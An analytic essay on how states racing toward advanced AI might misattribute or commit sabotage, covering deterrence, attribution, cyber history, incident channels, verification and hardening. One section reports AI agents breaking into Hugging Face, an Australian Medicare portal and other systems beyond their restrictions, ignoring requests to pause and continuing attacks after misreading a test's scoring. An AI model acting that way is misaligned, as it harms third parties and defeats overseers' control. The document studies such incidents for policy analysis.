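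Better engineering reduces the risk of retaliating for an accident, though it makes the remaining slumps look more suspicious. If the developer cuts accidental slumps from 5% of months to 1%, and the monthly chance of sabotage stays at 5%, a slump is 83% likely to be sabotage. But the government would then retaliate for an accident in only about 1% of months, instead of nearly 5%.

Investigators can also look for a broken part. Suppose they find one after 80% of accidental slumps and after 20% of sabotage cases, because some saboteurs plant one as a false explanation. Finding one then lowers the chance of sabotage from 49% to 19%. If every saboteur learned to fake faults so well that investigators also found a broken part after 80% of sabotage cases, finding one would leave the chance of sabotage at 49%.

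Even the people running a project can misjudge what has gone wrong. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, overloaded an internal software service and it stopped working. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let testing resume before it understood how far the agents had escaped their restrictions. Another team had seen agents breaking the rules in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how serious the rule-breaking was. In a race where everyone expected foreign sabotage, they might have suspected a foreign state.

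### Intrusions that nobody ordered

On 11 and 12 July, OpenAI's agents then broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face is an obvious target for anyone who wants to interfere with AI development. The company detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole operation, but it did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

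Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company turned to it because commercial AI models had refused to help, unable to tell an investigator from an attacker. The reconstruction showed what the intruder had done but not who it was. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not identify a culprit.

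OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, partly by luck. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and discovered that Hugging Face had already done so, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

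The agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. But as with any probe, the victim couldn't have known the motive during the intrusion. A published analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research gives some outside support to OpenAI's account of the motive, although OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

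After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found an earlier intrusion. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching public spending on medicine had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had seen some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff did not notice it until the next day.

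The Australian government treated the breach as a fault in its own security and a possible crime by a company. The agency responsible for Medicare rated the breach's impact as low and informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September. After the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, a task force began to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that officials would consider referring the case to the police. OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

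Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Code from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

The public learned who was responsible 10 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face, 97 days after the one in Australia, and at least three months after the earliest of Anthropic's. In each case, the identification depended on the developers. No government is reported to have treated any of the intrusions as an attack by a foreign state.

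This is only mildly reassuring. Australia could stay calm partly because the United States is its ally, and partly because it had not noticed the intrusion and so learned of it and its cause at the same time. If a Chinese ministry had found the same agent in June and traced it to an American company, it would have had 12 weeks to form its own theory before the company explained. OpenAI's confession was also believable because it embarrassed the company. If a hostile state said its laboratory's agent had acted by accident, it would be much less believable, because a state that had ordered the intrusion would say the same thing.

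Such accidents can also give cover to deliberate attacks. In an invented example, a rival government has a 4% chance each year of ordering an intrusion into an AI laboratory, and criminals in its country have a 1% chance of breaking in and leaving the same traces. An intrusion is then 80% likely to be the government's work. If runaway AI agents from the rival's companies add another 5% chance of such an intrusion, the figure falls to 40%. A victim that needs to be 75% sure before retaliating would no longer retaliate, and the rival government could attack more safely by blaming a runaway agent. Identifying the computer or AI model behind an intrusion would not solve this problem, because the victim would still have to find out whether anyone ordered it.

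Accidental intrusions by AI agents are now common enough to matter. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended. Some of these incidents were probably trivial, and better safeguards may make them rarer. But OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and the owners of those models may be less willing to disclose incidents.

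### Speed, intensity and control

A state that orders sabotage can also lose control of it. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains why cyber operations often disappoint governments. Attackers work secretly inside systems that somebody else designed and can change. They want to act quickly, cause intense effects, and control what those effects are and where they occur. Maschmeyer argues that improving one of these usually makes the others worse. For example, working faster leaves less time to study the target, and a larger effect touches more systems that the attacker doesn't fully understand. He examined five Russian operations against Ukraine and found that this trade-off kept most of them from achieving much strategic value.

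Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how slow a careful operation can be. The security company Symantec found evidence that work on the worm had begun by 2005 and that an early version was in circulation by 2007. Researchers discovered it only in June 2010. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, designed it to do damage only where it found equipment set up like that at Natanz.

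Even so, they did not control where the worm spread. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, around 40% of them outside Iran. Most of those infections did little harm because of the limits built into the worm, but they exposed the operation and let other countries study the code. Iran's enrichment programme recovered, and analysts still disagree about how long the attack delayed it.

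On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program, in Ukraine through accounting software that many companies there used. Within hours it spread to the worldwide networks of firms with Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and the American drug maker Merck put its losses at $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The program also reached companies in Russia. It is still unclear whether Moscow failed to foresee the spread or didn't care.

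Under MAIM, a government that finds out late about a rival's intelligence recursion needs an attack that works quickly and causes a long delay. Maschmeyer's argument implies that it will have little control over the results. It could avoid this by entering the rival's network years in advance and studying it, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did, but the rival may discover that preparation and mistake it for an attack already under way. A newly capable state would have had less time to prepare than an established one, so it might be more likely to cause an accident.

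Having more saboteurs also increases the chance that something goes wrong. If each of three operations has an independent 10% chance of spreading beyond its target, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Operations in the same network may interfere with each other. If one state disturbs the main cooling system and another disables its backup, each planning only a short interruption, together they could destroy the equipment.

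AI developers share many tools, data sets and open-weight models, so damage could spread easily between them. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents in July had tampered with the public models on its platform. Deliberate tampering with those models could have reached users in many countries, including the saboteur's own laboratories.

Saboteurs may use AI to escape the trade-off, since it can study a target faster than people can. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He attributes this to three of their characteristics and thinks AI will change all three, though not equally. Evidence from OpenAI suggests that control may improve least. Its agents worked fast and divided tasks among themselves, but they also adopted one another's goals and ignored one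 another's requests to pause. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer they needed, because they had misunderstood how the test was scored. A government that sent such agents to delay one training run could not be confident that they would stop there.

### Data centres on foreign soil

A physical attack is easier to aim than a cyberattack, but it can still have political effects beyond its target. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, for example, hit an American company's property on the territory of other states. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target such sites to harm their rivals.

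An attack on a foreign-owned data centre can bring at least three governments into a dispute, each of which may have allies. The host state has been attacked on its own territory and may have lost citizens. The owner's state has lost part of an AI project. Other states may find that their banks or hospitals depended on the same building.

A saboteur that considers only the owner's state will underestimate C, the expected cost of sabotage. In the usual invented case, with s = 0.5 and L = 100, suppose the owner's state accounts for 20 units of expected cost, the host for 10 and the customers' governments for 5. The saboteur thinks its threshold is 0.4, but it is 0.7. If it puts the chance of a rival's decisive advantage at 0.5, it attacks when it should have waited.

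The victims may also disagree about how to respond. A host country that wants to keep foreign investment might prefer to call an explosion an accident, while the owner's government wants to punish the attack publicly to deter others. The saboteur could then receive a conciliatory message from one government and a threat from the other, and have to guess which will decide what happens next.

Cyber sabotage of a shared data centre raises the same difficulty. The saboteur may be trying to disrupt only one training run, but the cooling and power systems also serve ordinary customers. If a hospital loses access to its records, the government of that country has to decide whether the country was attacked or the outage was a side effect of an attack on somebody else's project.

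### What players did when the attacker was unclear

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise run four times over two months from spring 2025. Fifty participants, including 17 current or former officials, played members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. The players had to advise the American president before anyone knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

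Players in every run discussed whether China was responsible, because their preferred response depended on it. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

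The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards a more aggressive response.

Some of these defensive steps would slow the defender's own work in an AI race. A government that isolates a data centre as a precaution interrupts the work there, just as a saboteur would. A rival might therefore delay a project by making its owners suspect an intrusion. Military precautions can also alarm a state that had nothing to do with the attack, especially if it sees forces moving before it hears an accusation.

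The exercises show how a group of informed Americans reasoned, but not how often a real government would choose the wrong enemy. RAND analysts took notes on the discussions rather than running a controlled experiment. The scenario was also designed around a loss of control over AI. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the players could not discover how China would react to an accusation or a request for help. They waited a week for an answer, which was optimistic compared with recent cases. Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI took nine days, even with the developer's cooperation.

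European governments have also begun to practise for AI-related crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes separate sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 of that country's senior officials playing cabinet members. An incident that several governments misread in different ways would be harder to rehearse, because the players would have to represent different states and receive different information.

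### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

Governments have usually responded to cyberattacks with restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20, most of it mild. Stuxnet damaged a programme that Iran considered vital, but Iran did not start a war over it. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the United States responded mainly with sanctions and criminal charges.

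Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans in a survey experiment were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. A cyberattack can also replace a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and officials told reporters that the United States had carried out cyberattacks instead.

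One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. But the two sides were already exchanging fire, so the hacking did not start the violence.

The record of cyber operations is less informative about severe attacks than its size suggests. Hundreds of known operations involved spying or brief disruption, but very few did damage on the scale of Stuxnet or NotPetya, and those few differed greatly from one another. If 200 similar and independent incidents had occurred without a war, we could be 95% confident that the chance of war from each was below about 1.5%. With only five such incidents, that upper limit would be about 45%.

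The reasons for past restraint may also apply less to AI projects. Victims have usually been able to repair the damage and wait for better evidence. A state that thinks it or its rival is months from superintelligence may feel unable to wait. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis, and that automated weapons could leave leaders less time to decide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another set of RAND exercises, in which players who thought that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The same belief would make an attack on a leading AI project seem much more serious than an attack on a company's accounts.

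Other features of AI projects favour restraint. If the developer can restore a saved copy of its model and lose only a few days, its government has little reason to risk a war. A government may also keep quiet about an attack to avoid revealing that its most important project was vulnerable. A state that expects to win the race also has more to lose from a war than one that expects to fall behind. The victim is therefore more likely to show restraint after a brief interruption it can hide than after an attack that destroys scarce chips or kills researchers.

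Sabotage that only delays a project has to be repeated, so a small risk of war from each attack can add up to a large one. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of starting a war, a frightened government might find the risk of a single attack acceptable. But if four states each attacked five times, the chance that at least one attack started a war would be about 18%.

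## Measures to prevent a mistaken strike among several states

Most proposals for preventing mistaken strikes assume two states, usually the United States and China. Some would work against any attacker, such as building data centres far from cities to limit the harm from an attack. Others rely on promises or shared information and are much less effective against states that don't take part.

### Red lines and escalation ladders

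If a government publishes its red lines, a rival is less likely to cross one unknowingly. Barnett and Scher set three conditions for a workable red line: other states can monitor the activity, it leads to something they want to prevent, and everyone knows about it. Their example is training a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability. Rivals would struggle to monitor that because they can't test a model its developer keeps secret.

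Published red lines also help a leader with several rivals find the strictest red line. Suppose each rival's strike threshold is independently and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and everyone puts the chance that the leader's project gains a decisive advantage at 0.3. The chance that the leader has already crossed at least one threshold is 17% with one rival and 60% with five. If four of the five truthfully announced thresholds above 0.3, the risk would fall back to 17%, all from the state that kept silent.

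Governments have a reason to bluff by announcing stricter limits than they would enforce. A leading state that crossed several of these limits without consequences might then ignore one that a rival would enforce.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also recommends that AI powers make the escalation ladder clear to one another, from spying up to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If everyone knows the ladder, a victim is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. But the paper recommends cyberattacks that leave few signs, and notes that training is unpredictable enough to hide them. If a victim doesn't recognise an attack, it can't tell how far up the ladder the attacker has gone.

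The escalation ladder is also harder to interpret when several states are on it. If three states each covertly caused a few processors to fail, the victim might see the combined damage and conclude that one enemy had begun an open attack. If one state spied on a project in March and another disabled its cooling in April, the victim might see a single enemy escalating. Barnett and Scher suggest avoiding large jumps in severity and agreeing on ways to de-escalate, but the victim would still have to know whom to negotiate with.

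### The US–China incident channel

A channel for reporting incidents could stop a government from mistaking an accident, or an intrusion by a runaway AI agent, for a deliberate attack. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create one. The American announcement says the channel is for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one says "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

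At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the US and China still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. But in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

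Experts disagree about what the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country might trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. A government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took about 12 weeks to tell Australia.

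A government that waits to explain an intrusion is less likely to be believed. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival government ordered an intrusion, and the rival then says it was an accident. If an innocent government would say this 90% of the time and a guilty one 60% of the time, the victim's estimate falls only to 40%. A report that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because a guilty government would rarely draw attention to its own operation. If an innocent government would send such an early report 50% of the time and a guilty one 5% of the time, the estimate falls from 50% to about 9%.

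A channel between two states can also shift suspicion onto a third. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China sabotaged its project, a 32% chance that Russia did and an 8% chance that North Korea did. If it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure, it would not retaliate against anyone. But if China then used the channel to prove its innocence, the chance that Russia was guilty would rise to 80%. The United States would then retaliate against Russia, which had no similar way to explain itself, despite a 20% chance that Russia was innocent.

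Governments also don't always take each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a rule could stop an automated system from launching missiles in response to a false alarm. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also covers only the United States and China, and it may not apply to AI agents that an intelligence agency sends to disrupt a training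 run.

### Verifying what a project is doing

Verification, which means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, could correct the most basic error, overestimating a rival's progress. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews ten methods and describes a way to evade each. Satellites can find large data centres without permission, but checking what the chips inside are doing requires access to the site or chips that report on their own use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for a dedicated American project to develop these methods, so that the United States could later agree to slow down.

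Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project will gain a decisive advantage, and its inspectors would recognise such a project 80% of the time. If they find nothing, its estimate falls to 8%. A state with no inspectors of its own is told only the result. If it thinks there is an even chance that the inspectors would report nothing whatever they saw, its estimate falls only to 20.5%. The isolated state in an earlier example, which attacks above a threshold of 20%, would still attack.

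Letting more states send inspectors would help, but each inspector might steal secrets or look for a way to sabotage the project later. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi military. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a site and report only whether the project complies. The states would have to agree on a system that none of them had tampered with, which becomes harder as more states take part.

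Verification may also become less reliable over time. Barnett and Scher warn that other states might not detect a small amount of extra training on an existing model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make it possible to advance AI beyond today's level without very large data centres, although they think frontier work may still need them.

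### Investigating incidents together

A joint investigation could correct a false alarm or clear a state the victim has wrongly blamed. The accused state might also accept findings it helped reach. But the victim would have to reveal how its project works and how it detects intruders.

Even friendly governments hesitate to share such information. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, Sweden declined to form a joint investigation team with Germany and Denmark because it did not want to share material related to its national security. An American AI lab would have much more reason to withhold its training logs from Chinese investigators.

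When several states are suspects, the guilty one may be among the investigators. If every investigating state must approve the findings, the guilty state can block them. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an international team investigating chemical attacks in Syria, after the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally. Leaving the suspects out avoids this problem but makes it easier for them to reject the result. Even an honest investigation can backfire if it uncovers more attacks without identifying the attackers, as the attribution model showed.

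### Moving data centres away from cities and bases

A state that sabotages a rival's data centre may kill more people than it intended, or the rival may mistake the strike for an attack on its armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend building data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with their missile silos. Delaney adds that data centres should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

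The United States has partly moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease land for AI data centres on five of its bases, and the Department of Energy selected four of its own sites. Two of these, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, also host nuclear weapons work. The bases and sites have land and guards, but a missile aimed at a data centre there could look like the first strike of a nuclear war.

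A state can move a data centre to a remote site without other states' agreement, and the move limits the harm whichever state attacks, even one with inaccurate missiles. But it also makes an attack more tempting. If the move cuts the expected cost of sabotaging the data centre from 20 to 12, with s = 0.5 and L = 100 as before, the strike threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.24. There might then be more attacks, although each would be less likely to start a war.

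### The dispute over hardening

Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could escape the other's retaliation. They propose similar understandings against fortifying data centres, because even rumours of fortification could alarm rivals. They also think fortification is impractical, because burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and stop them without missiles.

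States have reason to defend their AI projects because vulnerable projects are open to attack by reckless states as well as careful ones. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. A government that mistakenly believed a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre might then bomb the site and risk nuclear war.

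An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Three rivals, an isolated state and two nuclear powers, each put p at 0.25. The isolated state can only hack, with s = 0.25, C = 5 and L = 100. The nuclear powers can hack with s = 0.5 and C = 20, or fire missiles with s = 0.8 and C = 60. One nuclear power is calm (L = 100) and the other is frightened (L = 400). Hardening then cuts every state's chance of successful hacking to a fifth of what it was.

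| Rival | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated state | Hacks | Waits |
| Calm nuclear power | Waits | Waits |
| Frightened nuclear power | Hacks | Fires missiles |

Before hardening, the frightened power expects to lose 100 units by waiting, 80 by firing missiles and 70 by hacking. Hardening raises the expected loss from hacking to 110, so the power's best choice switches from hacking to firing missiles, a far more dangerous attack.

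This result depends on conventional missiles working, which Mazarr doubts. If the frightened power's missiles had only a 20% chance of success, it would expect to lose 140 units by firing them, so it would wait. The case for hardening is therefore strongest when a project is also hard to destroy physically.

### Keeping out some states but not others

A developer might try to keep reckless states out of its project while leaving it open to careful ones. Barnett and Scher note that MAIM already requires similarly selective security, strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for governments to get in. But ordinary security can only keep out unskilled intruders, and the least skilled states are not necessarily the most reckless. North Korea, for example, has capable hackers, while many cautious governments do not. Security that keeps a state out today may also fail within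 months, because open-weight models follow closely behind the leading ones.

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. American officials said the defences were not aimed at Russia, but Russia worried that they might one day weaken its deterrent. A laboratory that hardened its network against North Korea would have just as much trouble convincing China that the network was still vulnerable to Chinese sabotage.

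Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch, which could let chosen states halt a project without breaking into it. The owner could then harden the project against everyone else. If two of three governments had to agree before using the switch, an alarmed government could not use it alone to halt a harmless project.

However, states without access to the switch would be worse off than before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence can become unstable if even some of a project's adversaries can't sabotage it, because those states may see few other ways to survive. The owner might also find a way to bypass the switch, so a government with access might keep its hackers ready.

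### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with restraint and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would gather better intelligence so that neither panicked. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state could take control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes.

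Promises not to attack can last even between enemies. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. A promise between two states would not bind a third, but resilience would also protect a project from the third state's attacks. Mazarr's plan is therefore better suited to several rivals than his focus on the United States and China suggests.

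The plan's main weakness is that it depends on gradual progress. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change everything, and that governments may act on a mistaken belief that one exists. If rivals feared a sudden breakthrough, a leader that was hiding and dispersing its data centres would seem to be preparing for one. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will think this way.

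### An international halt

MIRI researchers would rather stop the race itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict frontier AI development and the research behind it, while allowing safe AI for narrower purposes. The coalition would start with transparency and confidence-building and move to full restrictions later. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and dismantle data centres or chip factories so that a secret breakout would take longer. If every project were far from superintelligence, a government would have less reason to strike on weak evidence.

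Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid. They expect each side to suspect the other of secret work and continue its own, unless verification and the threat of force back the treaty. Their criticism is of a voluntary pause, whereas the MIRI proposal includes verification and enforcement. The proposal still acknowledges that its success is hard to predict. Barnett and Scher add that if AI can already automate AI research, a breakout could be quick even with little computing power. States might then have to delete their most capable models, and they would have trouble proving that no copies remained.

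States outside the coalition would still be a problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest starting enforcement with severe economic sanctions, but think the measures would have to be very strong. If sanctions failed, the coalition might sabotage an outsider's project, perhaps because of the same intelligence errors that the agreement was meant to make less dangerous. Deciding together would reduce that risk only if members also stopped acting alone.

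### Limits that several powers have accepted

More than two powers have accepted limits on weapons or cyberattacks before, with mixed results.

| Agreement | What members accepted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five powers limited battleships and aircraft carriers | They scrapped ships but competed in cruisers; Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty expired in 1936 |
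| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests only underground | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain complied; France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No new nuclear-armed states | Most members complied; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights over one another's territory | Members made more than 1,500 flights; the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
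| United Nations cyber norms, 2015 | No damage to critical infrastructure in peacetime | Hackers cut power in Ukraine that December; the United States later charged Russian officers |

The test ban survived France and China's refusal to join because its members still benefited from their own restraint while those two states tested. An agreement against sabotage would protect its members less if a capable state stayed out, since one outsider can destroy a project that every member has promised to leave alone. The naval treaty worked best for battleships, which are large and easy to count, and it pushed competition into ships it did not cover. A limit on computing power might similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms.

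The cyber norms most closely resemble a ban on AI sabotage, and they have the weakest record. They were voluntary, and attackers could hope to avoid blame. Russia was already involved in fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2015, so its officials could have argued that the peacetime rule did not apply.

### Assurance from every rival

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any" rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. They present this as a source of stability, but it also means that a state that stops racing needs every capable rival to show restraint.

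Suppose five rivals each have an independent 10% chance of attacking a state that has stopped racing, and a rival that promises restraint has only a 1% chance. Without promises, the state faces a 41% chance of at least one attack. A promise from one rival reduces this to 35%, promises from four to about 14%, and promises from all five to 5%. An agreement between the United States and China alone might therefore do little to reassure either of them, depending on how dangerous the other states are and how much riskier it would be to keep racing.

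Stopping can also leave a state more exposed to attack. It may have opened its data centres to inspectors and agreed not to harden them, which would help an attacker from outside the agreement. The other members could promise to help it rebuild or to punish any attacker, but these promises would reassure it only if it believed them.

Ukraine's experience will make such promises harder to believe. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022, and the other two states had not committed to fight for Ukraine. Ukraine might not have been able to keep the weapons as a deterrent, though, because it never had full control of them.

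A leading state could also try to reassure all its rivals at once, including those outside any agreement. Delaney suggests that the United States could adopt rules requiring its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. This would lower the loss L that each rival expects, and so raise each rival's strike threshold. But rivals without access to the models could not check that the models followed the rules, and Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to constrain itself that much.
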